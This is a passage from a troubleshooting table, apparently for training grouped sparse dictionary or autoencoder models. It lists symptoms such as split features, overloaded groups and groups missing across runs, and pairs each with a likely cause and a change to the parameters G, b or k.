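| No group detects a known family | Too few groups | Raise G |
| Several groups share a feature, and their summed contributions need more than b dimensions | Groups are too small | Raise b |
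| Several groups share a feature, but their summed contributions fit in b dimensions | Training has split the feature | Lower k, then try Tournament Top-K |
| Many groups hold unrelated features | Groups are too large or too few | Lower b and use the freed directions to raise G |
| A group has one meaning but uses few of its dimensions | The feature is smaller than b | Keep b and trim the group |
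| Many groups have no counterpart in another run | Splits, or too little training data per group | Check for splits; if there are few, train on more data or lower G |
| A group identifies the member, but removing it hardly changes the output | Other groups or earlier layers supply the same information | Remove related groups together before changing b, G or k |
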